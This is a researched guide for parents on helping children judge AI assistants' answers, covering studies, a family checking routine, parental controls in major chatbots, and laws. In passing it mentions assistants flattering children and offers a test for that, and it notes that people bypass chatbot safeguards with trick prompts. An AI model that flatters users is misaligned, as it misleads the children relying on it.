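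In *Do You Trust It... or Check It?*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) mainly examined whether children check an AI's suggestion. They gave 12 children aged 8 to 10 a biology game in which an AI helper made a partly wrong suggestion. In the 11 usable sessions, one child accepted the suggestion, five questioned it, three looked for evidence, and two made no choice. Of the five who questioned it, three could name the mistake, one pointed to evidence in the game, and one just disagreed.

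These children did well, but the game made it easy. They had first read a card on the subject, and the screen offered the choice of accepting the suggestion, questioning it or looking for evidence. Because the suggestion was always partly wrong at that point, a child who questioned everything would also have seemed to be thinking carefully. A child's reasons are more informative than the choice itself, and parents can ask for them too, with a question such as "What made you doubt it?"

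Ozturk and colleagues had 115 learners, from second grade to high school, build chatbots. Afterwards, the middle and high school students rated themselves as more aware that chatbots make up answers. This is weak evidence because nobody tested the students and there was no comparison group.

Students designing their own chatbots could set how confident the chatbots sounded on a scale from 1 to 3. Elementary and middle school students chose 2.68 and 2.62 on average, while high school students chose 2.29 and designed their chatbots to state their limits more openly. The groups attended different programmes, so age may not fully explain the difference. Middle schoolers designed ten of their 34 hobby chatbots to give wrong or nonsensical answers. One student turned the confidence "way up" on a chatbot designed to be wrong, evidently understanding that a chatbot can sound certain whether or not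 it is right.

A parent who notices that a child trusts ChatGPT less after a talk can't conclude that the child has learned to tell good answers from bad ones. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), a trial with 274 participants, one group played the part of a language model in training and scored higher on AI literacy afterward than the control group (55.2 compared with 51.4). But trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups, by 0.43 points in the group that did the role-play and 0.37 in the control group. Both groups had heard about AI's limitations, which was probably enough to lower their trust.

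*Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) argues that AI literacy should adjust people's trust in AI rather than raise it. It says that beginners tend to reject AI's advice, people with moderate literacy trust it about as much as they should, and very heavy users may rely on it too much. The girls in the 2024 workshop were mostly beginners and trusted AI too much, so this pattern may not hold for children.

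### Why looking for blunders teaches less

Many of these lessons depend on the AI making an obvious mistake, which happens less often as models improve. If one answer in five is wrong, a child who asks 20 questions has a 99% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. If one in 100 is wrong, the chance is 18%, and the child would need to ask 69 questions to have an even chance. A child who looks for mistakes and finds none will reasonably conclude that there aren't any.

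The mistakes that remain are also harder to see. If a family repeated the puzzle game with a current assistant, it would probably solve the easy puzzles. Hana had learned that AI fails at these puzzles, which was true of GPT-4o, but lessons about one model's weaknesses become outdated when newer models replace it.

A parent can help a child practise judging answers by printing six short ones on a subject the child is studying, changing a fact in two of them, and asking which ones the child would use and why. The four correct answers matter as much as the altered ones, because a child who sees only mistakes may learn to reject every answer. Solyst and colleagues also included two correct answers in their game for the girls playing it to recognise.

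### What to discuss when the facts are right

An answer can mislead a child without containing a factual mistake. Media Education Lab's *The Media Literacy Buffer* suggests asking who built the chatbot, what the company might want and what the answer left out. Parents can also ask whether the answer includes flattery or persuasion.

| Subject | What can happen | A question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | The assistant praises a weak essay and the child stops revising | "Would it have said that to anybody?" |
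| Persuasion | It gives three true reasons for one side of an argument | "What would someone who disagrees say?" |
| Missing context | It names one inventor and leaves out the others | "Who or what isn't in this answer?" |
| The maker | A company gains when the child keeps chatting | "Who built this, and what might they want?" |

In two minutes, a parent can show a child how to test an assistant for flattery. The child pastes the same paragraph into two new chats, saying in one that they're proud of it and in the other that they think it's bad. The child can then see whether the assistant's verdict changes to match their own.

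Children also need to know when an answer doesn't need checking, because a child who has to verify everything is likely to give up checking. Media Education Lab describes a 2025 study of 580 university students in which good information skills protected critical thinking against the effects of depending on AI, but also left heavy AI users more tired.

Whether an answer is worth checking depends on how much harm a wrong answer could do and how long the check takes. A suggested name for a hamster doesn't need checking. A date in an essay is worth a minute spent looking it up in the textbook. A child should ask a parent or pharmacist how much medicine to take, however good the assistant's answer looks.

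Some checks are quick enough for a child to do almost every time. In the 2024 workshop, ChatGPT gave 1,147,010 as the product of 32,874 and 34,918. Rounding both numbers down to 30,000 and multiplying gives 900 million, so an answer of just over a million can't be right.

### The same answer at 9 and at 15

Suppose a child asks who invented the light bulb, and the assistant replies, "Great question! Thomas Edison invented the light bulb in 1879." The answer is roughly right but incomplete. Edison produced a practical bulb that year, but Joseph Swan showed one in England at around the same time, and other inventors had worked on electric lamps for decades.

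With a 9-year-old, the parent might start by saying, "Edison did make a famous one. Lots of inventions have more than one inventor, though." The parent can then ask a question the child can act on, such as "Where could we look to see if anyone else made one?" The child finds Swan in a library book and announces that the computer was wrong. "Was it wrong about Edison?" the parent asks. After some thought, the child decides that it was right about Edison but left somebody out. That's a very good answer for a 9-year-old, and the parent can stop there.

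A 15-year-old is more likely to be writing an essay, so before she starts, the parent asks, "How sure would you need to be to put that in?" She says that ChatGPT is usually right about this sort of thing. The parent agrees, which is honest and disarming, and asks whether "invented" means making the first bulb or the first one worth buying. She isn't sure, and the parent admits to not knowing either. She asks the assistant who else had a working bulb, opens one of the pages it links to, and learns that Edison and Swan later went into business together in Britain. She writes that Edison developed a practical bulb, and mentions Swan. The parent might also ask, probably on another day, whether a British textbook would tell the story differently.

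The 9-year-old gets both a statement and a question because the experiments don't establish a clear age for switching between them. The timing experiment compared children of 5 to 7 with children of 10 to 12, so it included no 9-year-olds. None of the experiments with comments included 15-year-olds, so the second conversation relies on the assumption that teenagers dislike lectures at least as much as 11-year-olds do.

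### How talk goes wrong

Lecturing is the easiest way for a parent to spoil such a conversation. The parent does most of the talking, the child answers "I know" or "fine", and an older child may begin defending the assistant. In Nathanson and Yang's experiment, older children liked the programme more after hearing the statements. A parent who notices they are lecturing should probably stop and try a real question another day, rather than one like "Don't you think you should have checked that?", which only states the parent's opinion.

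Parents are sometimes wrong about what an assistant can do. Those who last looked closely at chatbots in 2023 may say that chatbots can't do sums or search the web, and a child can disprove either claim in seconds. The parent may notice the mistake when the child produces the evidence or, more worryingly, when the child stops mentioning AI at home and asks the assistant to settle family arguments. Insisting on parental authority makes this worse. The parent could say "I was wrong about that. How did you check?" and let the child explain, since checking is what the parent was hoping to teach.

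Cynicism is harder to notice than overtrust because a parent who has been warning about overtrust is pleased to hear the child say "It's AI, so it's probably rubbish". But the child says this before reading the answer, and can't say what would change their mind. The parent can ask the child to name something the assistant got right this week and explain how they know it was right. If the child can't think of anything, the next conversation should be about a good answer.

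## Using an assistant together

A parent and child can have many of these conversations with the assistant open in front of them. But co-use only requires them to be in the same place, so it includes a parent answering email beside a child who is using ChatGPT. In *Characterizing LLM-Based Family Education through the Lens of Activity Theory*, a review of 53 studies of language models in family learning, Luo, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out that people can share an interface without really taking part together.

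Sitting with a child in silence may even do harm. Amy Nathanson's television research suggested that children take a parent's silence as approval, so a child whose father says nothing during a fight scene may conclude that the fight is all right. This may partly explain why co-viewing was associated with slightly worse outcomes in Collier and colleagues' meta-analysis. With an assistant, the risk comes when the child reads out a wrong answer and the parent nods.

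In an experiment by Reiser, Tessmer and Phelps (1984), young children watched *Sesame Street* with an adult. Some of the adults asked the children to name the letters and numbers on the screen and told them whether they were right, while others just watched. The children who got questions and feedback learned more letters and numbers. Since every child watched with an adult, the adult's presence alone can't explain the difference.

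The adults who watched *Sesame Street* with children only had to help them take in the lesson, because the show teaches letters correctly. An assistant can give wrong answers, so a parent who uses one with a child also has to help the child decide whether to believe what it says.

### When the child knows the tool better

Many parents know chatbots less well than their children do, unlike the adults in that experiment, who knew the alphabet. Lynn Schofield Clark's *Parental Mediation Theory for the Digital Age* (2011) proposed a strategy that suits this situation, called participatory learning, in which parents and children use digital media together and learn from each other. *Educating in the knowledge of New Media*, Family and Media's summary of the article, explains that parents still guide their children but also learn new things themselves, because the media keep changing for them too.

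A 13-year-old may know how to upload a photo of a worksheet or make the assistant search the web, while the parent may notice that a claim about the Tudors sounds odd or know which library book would settle it. UNICRI's *AI Literacy* (2025), a parents' guide from a United Nations research institute, advises parents who aren't experts to explore AI alongside their children and listen to their views. But two people who know little about a subject can both learn the same mistake, so they need a way to check the assistant's answers that doesn't rely on their own knowledge.

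Beneteau and colleagues (2019) placed Amazon Echo Dots in ten homes for four weeks and studied what happened when Alexa, the voice assistant, misunderstood someone. Family members helped one another by repeating the question, rewording it or suggesting what to say. *Family as a Third Space for AI Literacies* (Druga, Christoph and Ko, 2022) describes related work in which parents helped children identify what a voice assistant had assumed about their question.

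When Alexa failed to understand a child, everyone in the kitchen could hear it, so somebody usually stepped in. A chatbot's misunderstanding is harder to notice because it is more likely to give a fluent answer to a different question. For example, a child working on a project about planets might ask whether Mercury is dangerous and get a sensible warning about broken thermometers. A parent sitting nearby can ask, "What did it think you meant?" to help the child spot the mix-up.

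Druga and colleagues also ran a five-week study with 18 children aged 5 to 11 and 16 parents from 15 families. The families tried 11 activities, such as testing how software classifies images, questioning voice assistants, and designing an AI device without using a computer. The researchers identified eight roles parents played in helping their children learn.

The activities drew on research into joint media engagement, a broader term for people using media together. Its ideals include asking questions in dialogue, making something together, and focusing on content rather than control. In *The 4As*, Druga, Yip and colleagues (2022) propose a four-part framework: ask, adapt, author and analyze. Most families with a chatbot probably ask a lot but do little adapting, authoring or analyzing.

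According to the Raspberry Pi Foundation's *AI literacy research*, talk during such activities can lead families to think critically about what AI gets wrong. That seems likely, but the five-week study was designed to describe parents' roles, so it doesn't show how much better the children became at judging answers. The parents were also unusual, as six of the 16 had worked in technology design. Turing Post, a newsletter that interviewed Druga, goes too far in saying that using media together improves learning "dramatically". Its practical advice, that parents don't need to know everything but should be ready to say "let's check", is better.

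### Twelve families with a shared account

For *Exploring Families’ Use and Mediation of Generative AI*, Zhang and colleagues interviewed families in which a parent and a child had shared a ChatGPT account. They spoke to parents and children together over Zoom between February and May 2024.

Parents' choices depended partly on the risks and benefits they saw, which depended on what they knew. Teachers worried about cheating and overreliance, while parents in technology jobs worried more about data and intellectual property. Family habits also affected these choices. Half of the families extended their existing online safety rules to ChatGPT, and parents who already talked openly about technology were less interested in strict rules. Parents' choices could also change their views, as some discovered benefits only after trying ChatGPT with their child.

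Zhang and colleagues sorted the families into six profiles.

| Profile | Families | Parental control | Trust in ChatGPT | Co-use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptical | 1 | High | Low | Medium |
| Cautious | 1 | High | High | Low |
| Hands-on | 1 | High | Medium | Medium |
| Together | 3 | High | Medium | High |
| Trusting | 4 | Medium | High | Medium |
| Independent | 2 | Low | Medium | Low |

Half of the profiles describe a single family, so they are closer to portraits than to types.

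The skeptical family consisted of one parent and a teenage son. They liked playing games but had too few people for many of them, so they had ChatGPT hold a third player's cards. The son used it only with his parent, and they discussed their worries about AI over lunch and dinner. Companies had leaked the parent's data before, so the parent told chatbots about invented situations instead of real ones.

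During the interview, the researchers encouraged the parent and child to test whether ChatGPT tracked their location, so they asked it to find a nearby restaurant. It replied that it couldn't access their real-time location and suggested a map app. Both decided that it was lying, and the parent supposed that it knew where they were but wasn't allowed to say so. They had good reasons to be careful with their data, but the reply gave them no evidence of a lie. Using ChatGPT together helped them agree, but it didn't lead them to check their conclusion.

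The parent in the cautious family was a proficient programmer with a daughter aged between 8 and 12. This parent trusted ChatGPT's safeguards but knew that people had got around them with trick prompts, and so read the daughter's chats afterwards. The parent thought a child had to explore ChatGPT alone to understand it, saying "If you understand something, it becomes your knowledge," so the two didn't use it together.

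This parent nevertheless taught the daughter to compare ChatGPT's answers with other sources. A parent in one of the independent families, which had few rules and seldom used ChatGPT together, taught the same thing. So children can learn to check answers without much co-use, and frequent co-use does not always teach them to do so.

One of the "together" families came close to combining the two. They worked on school maths problems and then used ChatGPT to review and discuss their answers. When parent and daughter disagreed about the right method, they asked ChatGPT to explain the steps.

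The findings from these families don't show how common these behaviors are. Of the 11 families that gave their income, nine earned at least $100,000 a year, and 71% of the parents had a bachelor's degree or more. All the families had already chosen to share an account, and the children answered questions in front of their parents, so they may have been reluctant to admit to secret use.

### Software for a parent, a child and a chatbot

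Much of the software that researchers have designed for families to use together is for reading stories. *ContextQ* (2024), for example, suggests questions for a parent and child to discuss as they read. Its model is instructed to write open-ended questions suited to children aged 4 to 6. In *TaleMate* (2024), computer voices read some of the characters' lines, but only when the parent presses a button, so the family can stop to talk whenever it likes.

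*StoryBuddy* (2022), an older design, suggests questions when a parent is reading along and leads the reading when the parent is away. This would help on a busy evening, but it also gives the parent a reason to leave.

Systems from 2025 do more than offer questions. Luo and colleagues describe CharacterCritique, in which several AI characters give a child conflicting views of a story. Parents and children who used it talked back and forth less than during ordinary reading but covered more topics. That could mean the discussion was richer or more hurried, and the number of turns doesn't show which. Another system, SET-PAiREd, lets parents review what an educational robot will teach and choose how much to take part. The review also includes a 2026 study of Chinese families in which younger relatives helped older ones learn to use generative AI responsibly, very close to what Clark had in mind.

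Not every parent wants such a system. *Understanding Parents' Complex Views of AI for Children's Pretend Play* (Oh, Namvarpour and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with ten US parents. They imagined that AI might help them join in family games, but opposed using it for children's play without understanding how it works and how it might affect a child over time.

Luo and colleagues found that researchers seldom recorded who in the family noticed a bad answer, corrected it or explained the failure to the child. This gap is serious because a parent who quietly fixes each answer before the child sees it gives the child better answers but no practice in judging them. Many of the studies also covered only short sessions, and none focused on siblings, although a child may well ask an older sister about ChatGPT.

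### A routine for checking an answer together

A family can check an assistant's answers together using only paper, the assistant and one other source. For example, a 10-year-old studying seventeenth-century London might want to know whether the Great Fire ended the plague.

1. **Write first.** Parent and child each write an answer without showing it. The child writes, "Yes, it burned the rats." The parent, who learned the same story at school, writes "Yes."
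2. **Ask.** The child types the question without mentioning either answer, so that the assistant can't simply agree with them. It replies that historians doubt the story. Plague deaths had already fallen before the fire in September 1666, and the fire missed the suburbs where the plague had been worst.
3. **Mark the differences.** They underline both reasons, since neither of them had written anything like that.
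4. **Check one claim.** They choose the fall in deaths, because the assistant's answer would look much weaker if the plague had still been raging that summer. A library book says that the worst months were in 1665 and that the king had returned to London by February 1666.
5. **Decide.** The child speaks first and says whether to accept the answer, reject it or leave it open, and why. She accepts it because the book agrees about the dates. The parent says, "I believed that for thirty years and never looked it up."

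The parent and child write down their own answers before reading the assistant's because a fluent answer can easily replace a vague idea, and both may then feel that they knew it all along. They hide their answers from each other so that the child doesn't copy the parent. The child also gives her verdict on the assistant's answer first, so that she doesn't just defer to her parent instead of the assistant.

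Marking the differences makes a vague doubt specific enough to look up. In *On the Good-Enough Effect*, Zanardi, Dedò and Landoni (2025) studied children reflecting on AI-generated portraits of themselves. They warn that children may notice the limitations of generative AI without meaningfully challenging them.

The routine can miss an error that parent, child and assistant all share. If the assistant had repeated the popular story about the fire, the family would have had nothing to underline. The matching answers would have looked like strong evidence, but all three may have learned the story from similar books. Checking one claim is therefore worthwhile even when everyone agrees. Asking a second chatbot is a poor substitute, since it may have been trained on many of the same texts.

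The routine takes about ten minutes, so once a week is probably enough, on a question where a wrong answer would matter. The parent can choose which claim to check at first, but after a few weeks the child should choose. A teenager can do the routine alone by writing down an answer before asking the assistant. It suits schoolwork and family arguments about facts better than private worries.

### When the parent trusts the assistant too much

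The routine works badly if the parent believes whatever the assistant says. Eight of the 12 families in Zhang and colleagues' study trusted generative AI more than other technologies. One parent in a trusting family had no real concerns about ChatGPT because it had "limits built in", but limits on harmful content don't prevent factual errors such as wrong dates. Children may also pick up their parents' views. Druga and colleagues cite earlier work in which parents' ideas about machine intelligence influenced how intelligent their children thought machines were.

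Signs of overtrust include a parent crossing out their own answer before anyone has checked, or skipping the fourth step because "it's usually right". Another is using the assistant to end an argument, as two of the 12 families did. It is reasonable to ask it to explain a maths method, because both people can follow the steps and look for a mistake, but asking who is right about bedtime treats it as a judge.

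Keeping the sheets of paper makes the habit easier to see. Suppose that over ten weeks the parent and the assistant disagree eight times, the parent gives way at once every time, and the checks later support the assistant in six cases. The parent is accepting every answer, as Ana did, even though six out of eight looks like good judgment.

A parent who finds this pattern can make it a rule to give a reason other than "it sounds sure" before changing an answer. They can also swap roles for a few weeks, with the child picking a claim and the parent looking it up. The child should be allowed to say "We haven't checked that yet", and the parent should then check.

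## Parental controls in AI products and the laws behind them

A family can follow that routine with any account. Limits and monitoring depend more on the company, because a parent can only switch on the controls the product offers.

### What parents can set

The table compares five products as of early December 2026. It draws on OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*, and help pages from Google and Microsoft. The Character.AI row relies on guides by the British online safety charity Internet Matters and Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner.

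| Product | Minimum age | How a parent links | What the parent can limit | What the parent sees | Can the child leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 13 | One side invites and the other accepts | Hours, voice, images, memory, sensitive content | Alerts about serious danger, but no chats | Yes, and the parent gets a notice |
| Meta AI | 13 | Supervision in Meta's Family Center | Time, breaks, a stricter content setting | Up to ten topics from the past week, and alerts | Meta's guide to topics doesn't say |
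| Gemini | Under 13 only if a parent allows it | Google Family Link | Access, on or off | An email when a child under 13 first uses it | Only if the parent approves |
| Character.AI | 13, or 16 in the EU | Optional reports | Little, as the company itself bars under-18s from open-ended chat | Activity and time spent | The ban applies without a link |
| Copilot | 13, or higher in some countries | Microsoft family group or device settings | Access, hours, features such as voice and AI companions | Microsoft's list of controls includes no view of chats | Depends on the device or group |

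When a parent and teenager link their ChatGPT accounts, OpenAI reduces graphic content, viral challenges, extreme beauty ideals, and romantic, sexual or violent role-play. Only the parent can turn this filter off.

A parent can't tell from Meta's list of topics exactly what a teenager asked Meta AI about. If the teenager asks about one sub-topic, Meta shows the main topic with all its sub-topics. A question about a sprained ankle would come under health and well-being, which also covers substance use and recovery, so a parent could easily worry about the wrong thing. The teenager sees the same topics, and the two can at least look at them together. A topic also appears when Meta AI refused to answer, according to Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026).

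Until October, these lists left out the separate Meta AI app. On 5 October, Meta extended supervision to the app, along with a "Limited Content" setting that narrows what the assistant will discuss (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*). Later that month, Meta began notifying parents about certain conversations with Meta AI (Bell, 2026, *Meta will now alert parents if teens 'repeatedly' search for self-harm content*).

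Google gives parents the least choice, since they can only allow Gemini or block it. Oberoi (2026), in *Google could soon let you put your kids' Gemini chats on*, calls this approach all or nothing. Code in Google's Android app suggests that the company is working on daily time limits. Schenck and AssembleDebug (2026), in *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm*, found similar signs of alerts to parents, including a banner that would tell the child about them. Google may never release either feature. It doesn't offer Gemini to supervised children in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

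Family Link is harder for a teenager to leave than ChatGPT's controls. Teenagers in some countries used to be able to end supervision themselves. After public criticism in January 2026, Google began requiring a parent's approval, according to Bitdefender's *Google Backtracks on Teen Parental Controls After Public Backlash*.

Parents can also block assistants on the device. *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* lists Apple's Screen Time, which can block Apple's AI features and ChatGPT extension, and Amazon's Alexa+ Kids, which has content and time restrictions.

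Two companies have replaced parental choice over AI companions with their own age restrictions. Meta's *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (2025) described planned controls that would have let parents switch off chats with AI characters or block individual characters. According to Meta's current guide, nobody under 18 can chat with the characters. Character.AI limited under-18s to two hours of chat a day, then ended open-ended chat for them in November 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported. They can still make videos and stories.

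### How a company decides who is a child

Parental controls work only if the company knows that a user is a child and which adult is the parent. A teenager can avoid them by giving a false birth date or by never accepting a parent's invitation.

OpenAI tries to solve the first problem with age prediction, software that estimates from an account whether its user is under 18. Users get ChatGPT for Teens if they give an age from 13 to 17 or if the software judges them to be under 18. The software's judgment applies whatever birth date is in the profile, according to ABC13 Houston's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026). When OpenAI announced the system in 2025, it said it would use the teen settings if it was unsure of a user's age. That protects more teenagers but gives more adults a restricted product.

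According to Internet Matters, Character.AI asks for a selfie, and sometimes an identity document, before it allows open-ended chat. ParentsTogether, a US campaign group, objected after the ban that new users who said they were adults faced no age check. The two reports may describe different dates, but a company that checks only users who say they are children will miss children who lie about their age.

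Even a good age check doesn't identify a child's parent. In the linking process OpenAI describes, the teenager and the adult only have to accept each other, so a 14-year-old could probably link to an older cousin. A teenager can also link one account and use another. Microsoft has at least blocked the easiest way to avoid account settings, which was to use Copilot without signing in. According to Microsoft's *Safe Participation Framework* (2026), everyone must now sign in.

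Age prediction matters more than linking parents' accounts for basic safety. Suppose 1,000 teenagers use an assistant and 50 have linked a parent. The company recognises 80% of the other 950 as teenagers and gives them the teen version, which leaves 190 with the adult version and no parent involved. Doubling the number of linked families would reduce that to 180, while recognising 90% of unlinked teenagers instead would reduce it to 95.

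The teen version still has to be safer than the adult one. Linking accounts lets a parent choose rules for a particular child.

### Agents that can act for a child

Some AI products are agents, which carry out tasks such as sending an email or buying something. Neither OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT for Teens nor Meta's guide to topics mentions whether a 15-year-old can use one, though families should be able to find this out easily. OpenAI's list of settings for linked parents has no switch for email or purchases. OpenAI's alerts about disordered eating don't cover the Work and Codex tools.

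Google takes the more cautious approach of withholding some Gemini features from supervised children. Until other companies give a clear answer, a parent can check which accounts the assistant has access to. An agent can't spend money without a way to pay, so the saved cards on a child's phone or shopping account matter more for limiting spending than any chat filter.

The usual strategies also work poorly for agents. A list of topics might show that a child discussed shopping, but not that the agent had ordered three pairs of shoes. A better control would require a parent to approve each purchase, as app stores already do.

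### Plenty of limits, little help with talking

Pamela Wisniewski and colleagues (2017) examined 75 Android apps meant to keep teenagers safe online. About 89% of the features were for parental control, and nearly all of these monitored or restricted what the teenager did. Few features helped parents and teenagers talk, and few supported teenagers' self-regulation, which includes noticing their own behaviour, controlling impulses and coping with risks.

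Controls for AI assistants have a similar balance, though teenagers get slightly more to work with.

| Strategy | Built into a product | Offered as advice |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictive mediation | Blocked hours, feature switches, content settings, access on or off | Suggested family rules |
| Monitoring | Topics, activity reports, alerts, first-use emails | Ways to respond to an alert |
| Active mediation | A link from Meta's topics to questions for parents | Conversation starters and family guides |
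| Co-use | No dedicated feature in the five products compared | Suggestions to explore the tool together |
| Teen self-regulation | Break reminders, and study hours that a teenager can set | Introductions to the safety features |

A parent whose account is linked to their child's can limit ChatGPT's hours of use, voice, images, memory and sensitive content. Alerts are the only form of monitoring. OpenAI puts its guides and tips for talking with children on separate pages. This emphasis on restriction may be partly because a company can count how often parents use a switch and easily demonstrate the switch to a regulator. Building a timer is also easier than getting a teenager to talk.

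Meta does more than most companies to connect monitoring with conversation. It worked with the Cyberbullying Research Center on 11 open-ended questions for parents to ask their teenagers. One is whether AI has ever told the teenager something that turned out to be wrong. If the teenager has never caught a mistake, the accompanying tip suggests asking how they would know. That question comes much closer to teaching discernment than anything on a settings page. Another suggestion is to ask the teenager for a demonstration.

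Google likewise advises parents to explore Gemini with their child and help the child think critically about its answers. None of these companies presents evidence that parents follow the advice or that it improves children's judgment.

Co-use wouldn't need much new technology. Copilot already has group chats, which a parent and child could perhaps use to ask the assistant questions together. Microsoft mentions group chats to families only as a feature that parents can turn off.

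### What 24 parents wanted from the conversation itself

Most controls allow or block a conversation. John Driscoll, Yulin Chen and colleagues interviewed 24 US parents of children aged 6 to 18 to learn how they would change a conversation once it had started, for *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots*.

The researchers used a language model to invent exchanges between a child and a chatbot. Four other parents rated how realistic and concerning 66 of them were, and the researchers kept 12 that seemed realistic and on which the ratings differed. In one, a child asks how to open a door without a key, and in another, a child types "I love you". The 24 parents then went through as many of the 12 as they could in 45 minutes, saying what worried them and how they would rewrite the chatbot's reply.

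| What parents wanted the chatbot to do | Parents who raised it, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Correct the child's understanding, for example by explaining what is wrong with a request | 19 |
| Ask what the child means, or offer emotional support | 17 |
| Send the child to a parent or another source of help | 16 |
| Refuse, or leave certain things out | 14 |
| Use language and ideas that suit the child's age | 9 |

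The exchange about a locked door shows why a simple filter disappoints parents. The chatbot refused to help, citing safety and the law, but the child might have been locked out of their own house. One parent said the refusal made the chatbot seem broken. Fourteen parents wanted a chatbot to ask what the child was trying to do in at least one of the exchanges. A clarifying question would help a child who really is locked out, though it won't stop one who is willing to lie.

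Parents also wanted the assistant to give children reasons. One suggested telling the child that a locked door is usually locked for a purpose. Another objected to the word "asphyxiation" in a warning about a gas stove, because a child who doesn't understand it misses the warning. When a child asked how to get round a school's internet filter, some parents disliked the suggestion to wait until the child got home, which followed the school's rule but undermined the family's.

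Ten parents wanted the chatbot to send the child to a parent or the family for guidance, and seven mentioned other support, which matters for a child who can't safely discuss a problem at home. One parent proposed helplines and school counsellors for children reluctant to approach their parents.

Driscoll and colleagues conclude that parents want controls they can tailor to the child and the conversation. None of the products compared lets a parent write an instruction such as "Ask her what she means before you refuse." The nearest equivalents are content settings that apply equally to all teenagers.

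There are reasons not to build a product directly from these wishes. The researchers chose exchanges that divided parents, so the interviews don't show how often ordinary conversations would cause concern. Each exchange was one question and one reply, so the study didn't cover conversations that drift gradually. The researchers also didn't ask children what they thought. At some point, 20 of the 24 parents worried about the child's intentions, which rewriting the assistant's reply can't settle.

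The study is even less informative about discernment. The 12 exchanges dealt with topics such as fire, hacking, cruelty and affection rather than wrong answers to schoolwork. Only one parent asked for a chatbot that encouraged the child to reflect. Parents may have been reacting to the examples they saw, and might have asked for something different if they had been shown a fake quotation in a history essay.

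### How many parents use the controls, and whether they work

Companies publish little about how many families use parental controls. Meta reported in April 2026 that the number of US teenagers under parental supervision had more than doubled in a year, but it gave no starting figure, so the report doesn't show what share of teenagers are supervised.

Snapchat's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, told US senators in January 2024 that about 20 million American teenagers used the app and that about 400,000 of them, or 2%, had linked their account to a parent's. The figure is old and comes from a messaging app, so uptake of parental controls in AI assistants could be higher, particularly after so much news about chatbots and self-harm.

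In Driscoll and colleagues' study, 11 of the 21 parents whose child had used a chatbot said they monitored or adjusted that use. This can't be compared directly with Snapchat's 2%, because looking over a child's shoulder counts as monitoring but not as linking. Parents who volunteer for a study about chatbots are also probably more interested in them than most parents.

Google's latest attempt to make parental controls easier to use is an AI assistant, which Brooks (2026) introduced on 1 December in *Ask Family Link makes managing parental controls easier*. Parents can ask it to help manage settings, explain a child's screen time or give advice. It may help parents who get lost in menus, but it won't reach those who have never opened Family Link. Parents who use it should still check that it changed the right setting.

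Evidence on whether parental controls work is mixed. Mariya Stoilova, Monica Bulger and Sonia Livingstone covered 40 studies in their rapid review, *Do parental control tools fulfil family expectations for child protection?* Some of the studies found benefits, others found little or no effect, and some found harm, such as conflict at home or a loss of trust. The review covers older technologies, so we can't use it to predict what ChatGPT's settings will achieve, but it gives good reason to doubt that installing a control is enough.

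Content settings are harder for software to enforce than time limits. OpenAI acknowledges that people can deliberately bypass its content safeguards. Common Sense Media tested Gemini's version for teenagers and judged it essentially the adult product with extra filters. Its testers found that Gemini replied no differently to younger and older teenagers and regularly missed warning signs. ChatGPT's failure to send alerts in the later tests is another reason not to rely on software to judge what a child means.

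### What the law requires

Laws on children and chatbots differ in the role they give parents. Some require a parent's consent, some put duties on the company regardless of what the parent wants, and a few do both. The table gives the date of each step, and lawmakers may have amended, passed or dropped the bills and the Chinese draft since then.

| Place | Measure | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
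| United States | Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) | Requires a parent's consent before a covered service collects personal data from a child under 13 | In force; most duties under the amended rule applied from April 2026 |
| California | SB 243, on companion chatbots | Requires a protocol for suicidal thoughts and, for known minors, break reminders and limits on sexual content | In force since January 2026 |
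| California | AB 1043, on age signals | Has the parent give a child's age when setting up a device, which then passes an age bracket to apps | Signed in October 2025, to take effect in January 2027 |
| US Congress | CHAT Act | Would require a parent's consent and a linked account before a minor uses a companion chatbot | Introduced in September 2025 |
| US Congress | GUARD Act | Would ban AI companions for minors | Introduced in October 2025 |
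| Italy | Law 132 of 2025 | Requires a parent's consent for under-14s to use AI | In force since October 2025 |
| United Kingdom | Online Safety Act and Children's Code | Puts safety duties on covered services and requires a clear sign when a parent monitors a child | In force; in February 2026 the government announced plans to cover more chatbots |
| Australia | Online safety industry codes | Require companies to keep children from sexual and self-harm material, including on companion chatbots | Chatbot duties in force since March 2026 |
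| China | Draft rules on human-like AI | Would require a mode for minors, with controls for guardians | Published in December 2025 |

California's SB 243 requires a company to remind a known minor at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. The law doesn't require parental controls, and the reminders apply whether or not a parent has done anything. AB 1043 relies on the parent to enter the child's real age. If a parent hands down an old phone without setting it up again, apps could get the wrong age signal.

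The two federal bills would give parents different roles. The CHAT Act would also require companies to tell a parent if a minor's conversation involved suicidal thoughts. Parents couldn't let a minor use an AI companion under the GUARD Act, even if they thought it was harmless.

Italy's simple age rule may be the hardest to apply. A 13-year-old meets OpenAI's minimum age for ChatGPT but still needs a parent's consent under Italian law. At 14, the child can consent alone if the information about data use is clear enough. A parent can consent once, within seconds, and never discuss AI with the child again.

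In Britain, the Online Safety Act covers chatbots that search the web or let users share content with one another, but it left gaps for those that do neither. Under the Children's Code, which the data protection regulator enforces, a service that lets a parent watch a child's activity must let the child see when this is happening. The banner in Google's unreleased code would fit that rule. Schenck and AssembleDebug worry that such a notice could discourage teenagers from discussing their mental health, which is possible, but a child who later discovers secret alerts may stop talking to the parent as well.

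Australia's rules mostly don't rely on parents. Companies must use age checks to keep children away from the material the country's codes cover. A separate minimum age of 16 for social media accounts applies even if a child's parents would allow an account earlier.

China's draft rules would give guardians the most control. Companies would need a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to a minor. Guardians could then receive safety alerts, read summaries of use, block particular characters, limit time and prevent spending. These controls go well beyond what Western companies offer, and a teenager in China might reasonably find them oppressive.

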